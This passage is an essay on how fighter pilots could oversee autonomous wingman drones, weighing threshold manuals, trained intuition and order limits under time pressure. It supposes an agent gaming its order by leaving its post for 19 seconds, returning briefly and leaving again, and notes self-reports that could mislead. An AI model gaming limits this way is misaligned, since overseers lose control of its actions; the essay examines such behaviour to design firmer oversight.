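Search's manual would settle most of the decision before take-off. He has not published any thresholds, but invented figures show how they could work. Suppose that wrongly interrupting a sound manoeuvre costs 10 points and wrongly leaving a bad one alone costs 20. If *p* is the probability that the turn is sound, the pilot should interrupt when

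10*p* < 20(1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* < 2/3.

Suppose tests show that 90 per cent of such turns are sound when there is a missile warning but only 30 per cent when there isn't. The pilot could then leave the wingman alone when there is a warning and otherwise send it to the safe heading, without doing any arithmetic in the cockpit. The display would have to show the warning clearly and indicate whether the day's conditions match those of the tests.

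Wood proposes that the pilot rely on gut feeling. Someone who has watched the software dodge hundreds of simulated missiles may recognise an unexpected turn, and should call the wingman back if it looks wrong. The display should therefore show the aircraft's movements just as the pilot saw them in training. Wood thinks explanations can help an experienced handler but can also dull the handler's instincts. His examples are pilots and tank commanders who sense that something is wrong with the vehicle they are sitting in. A pilot sees a wingman several kilometres away only as a symbol on a screen, and so has much less information on which to base an intuition.

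Meaningful human command would have the pilot compare the turn with the limits in the order. The pilot might have allowed the wingman to leave its post for up to 20 seconds to evade, but never to come within 500 metres of the fighter. Five seconds into the turn, the wingman is still within both limits, so the pilot does nothing. If the wingman is still away at 20 seconds, the pilot treats the cover as lost, whatever the reason. The display would need to show the order in force, the time left and whether the jammer is still working.

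This is the most useful of the three answers for a self-preserving tactic, because the pilot doesn't have to guess the machine's purpose. But an agent could learn to leave for 19 seconds, return for one and leave again, so the order would also have to cap its total time away. Even 20 seconds without jamming may be long enough for a missile to reach the pilot.

These displays can't rely entirely on what the wingman reports about itself. An aircraft that has miscalculated its own weight won't report the error, and one that has mistaken a decoy for a missile will report that it is evading a missile. The pilot's own missile warning, or another wingman's radar, would provide a separate check. The display should also show only facts, such as "jammer off". A learned policy may not store its reasons in a form that software can read, so a label such as "protecting you" could be a guess by a different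 program.

### Too little time

Five seconds may be optimistic. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned on 1 December that mental workload was already overwhelming operators. He wants decisions about CCAs to be "largely intuitive", and compared the ideal controls to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

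Officials and companies have proposed three to eight wingmen per fighter. If each wingman surprised its pilot once every ten minutes, a pilot with eight would face a surprise every 75 seconds on average. In combat the surprises would also come in bunches, since a salvo of missiles could make all eight turn at once.

Search would reply that his manual accounts for the shortage of attention before the mission, so a commander could assign fewer wingmen or easier tasks. Wood answers that a trained feeling is faster than reading an explanation. Hepworth and colleagues would say that the pilot shouldn't be judging every turn. The replies from Search and Hepworth are stronger because both would reduce the number of decisions. A quick judgement helps only if it is right, and Wood offers no experiment showing that handlers' instincts about such software are accurate at speed.

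### Approving out of habit

If nine surprises in ten are sound, a pilot who never interferes will be right 90 per cent of the time but miss every malfunction. Printing the 90 per cent figure in a manual could encourage that habit. Search could reply that the figure varies with the task and conditions, so it should fall in conditions the agent handles poorly. That helps only if the tests covered those conditions and the pilot notices the change.

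Wood's training is a better remedy here, since a handler who has repeatedly made the system fail will find it harder to assume the system is right. Hepworth and colleagues recommend "trust but verify", and under their limits the pilot would not have to approve minor changes. But in their example the vehicle is already on the detour when the commander approves it, and refusing would mean turning round with a wounded soldier aboard. A pilot asked to approve a manoeuvre that a wingman has already half completed will nearly always say yes.

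### The cost of stopping every surprise

A cautious air force could tell pilots to interrupt anything they didn't expect. Search objects that this would turn an expensive autonomy programme into "just another drone". He argues that if the service won't let agents improvise, it should buy more remotely controlled drones or missiles.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled a system that withdraws authority from an AI automatically. In their simulation, a human and an AI weigh the military advantage of a cyberattack on a city's air defences against the harm to civilians. The AI's authority changes at the rate

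0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

At the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness is 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.35, so the rate is 0.18 and the AI's authority grows. A separate rule cuts that authority when the human's workload passes a safety threshold. After about half an hour, trust collapses and the AI abruptly loses its authority. The military advantage turns negative, while the risk to civilians stays high.

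In the equations, military advantage depends partly on the AI's authority, so the simulation was bound to show some loss of advantage when authority fell. The simulation therefore illustrates Search's objection more than it supports it. The workload rule would be especially awkward for a wingman, because it would return control of the aircraft to the pilot when the pilot was busiest.

Letting a wingman finish every unexpected manoeuvre also risks a collision with a crewed aircraft. TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* reports that the US Marine Corps still regards keeping CCAs from hitting nearby crewed aircraft as a major challenge. Search accepts that an agent that saves a pilot by distracting an enemy could also kill one in a collision. His choice between improvising agents and remotely controlled drones therefore leaves out the options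 in between. A pilot could interrupt any unexplained turn towards the fighter by a wingman within a kilometre or two, but let one 20 kilometres ahead finish its manoeuvre.
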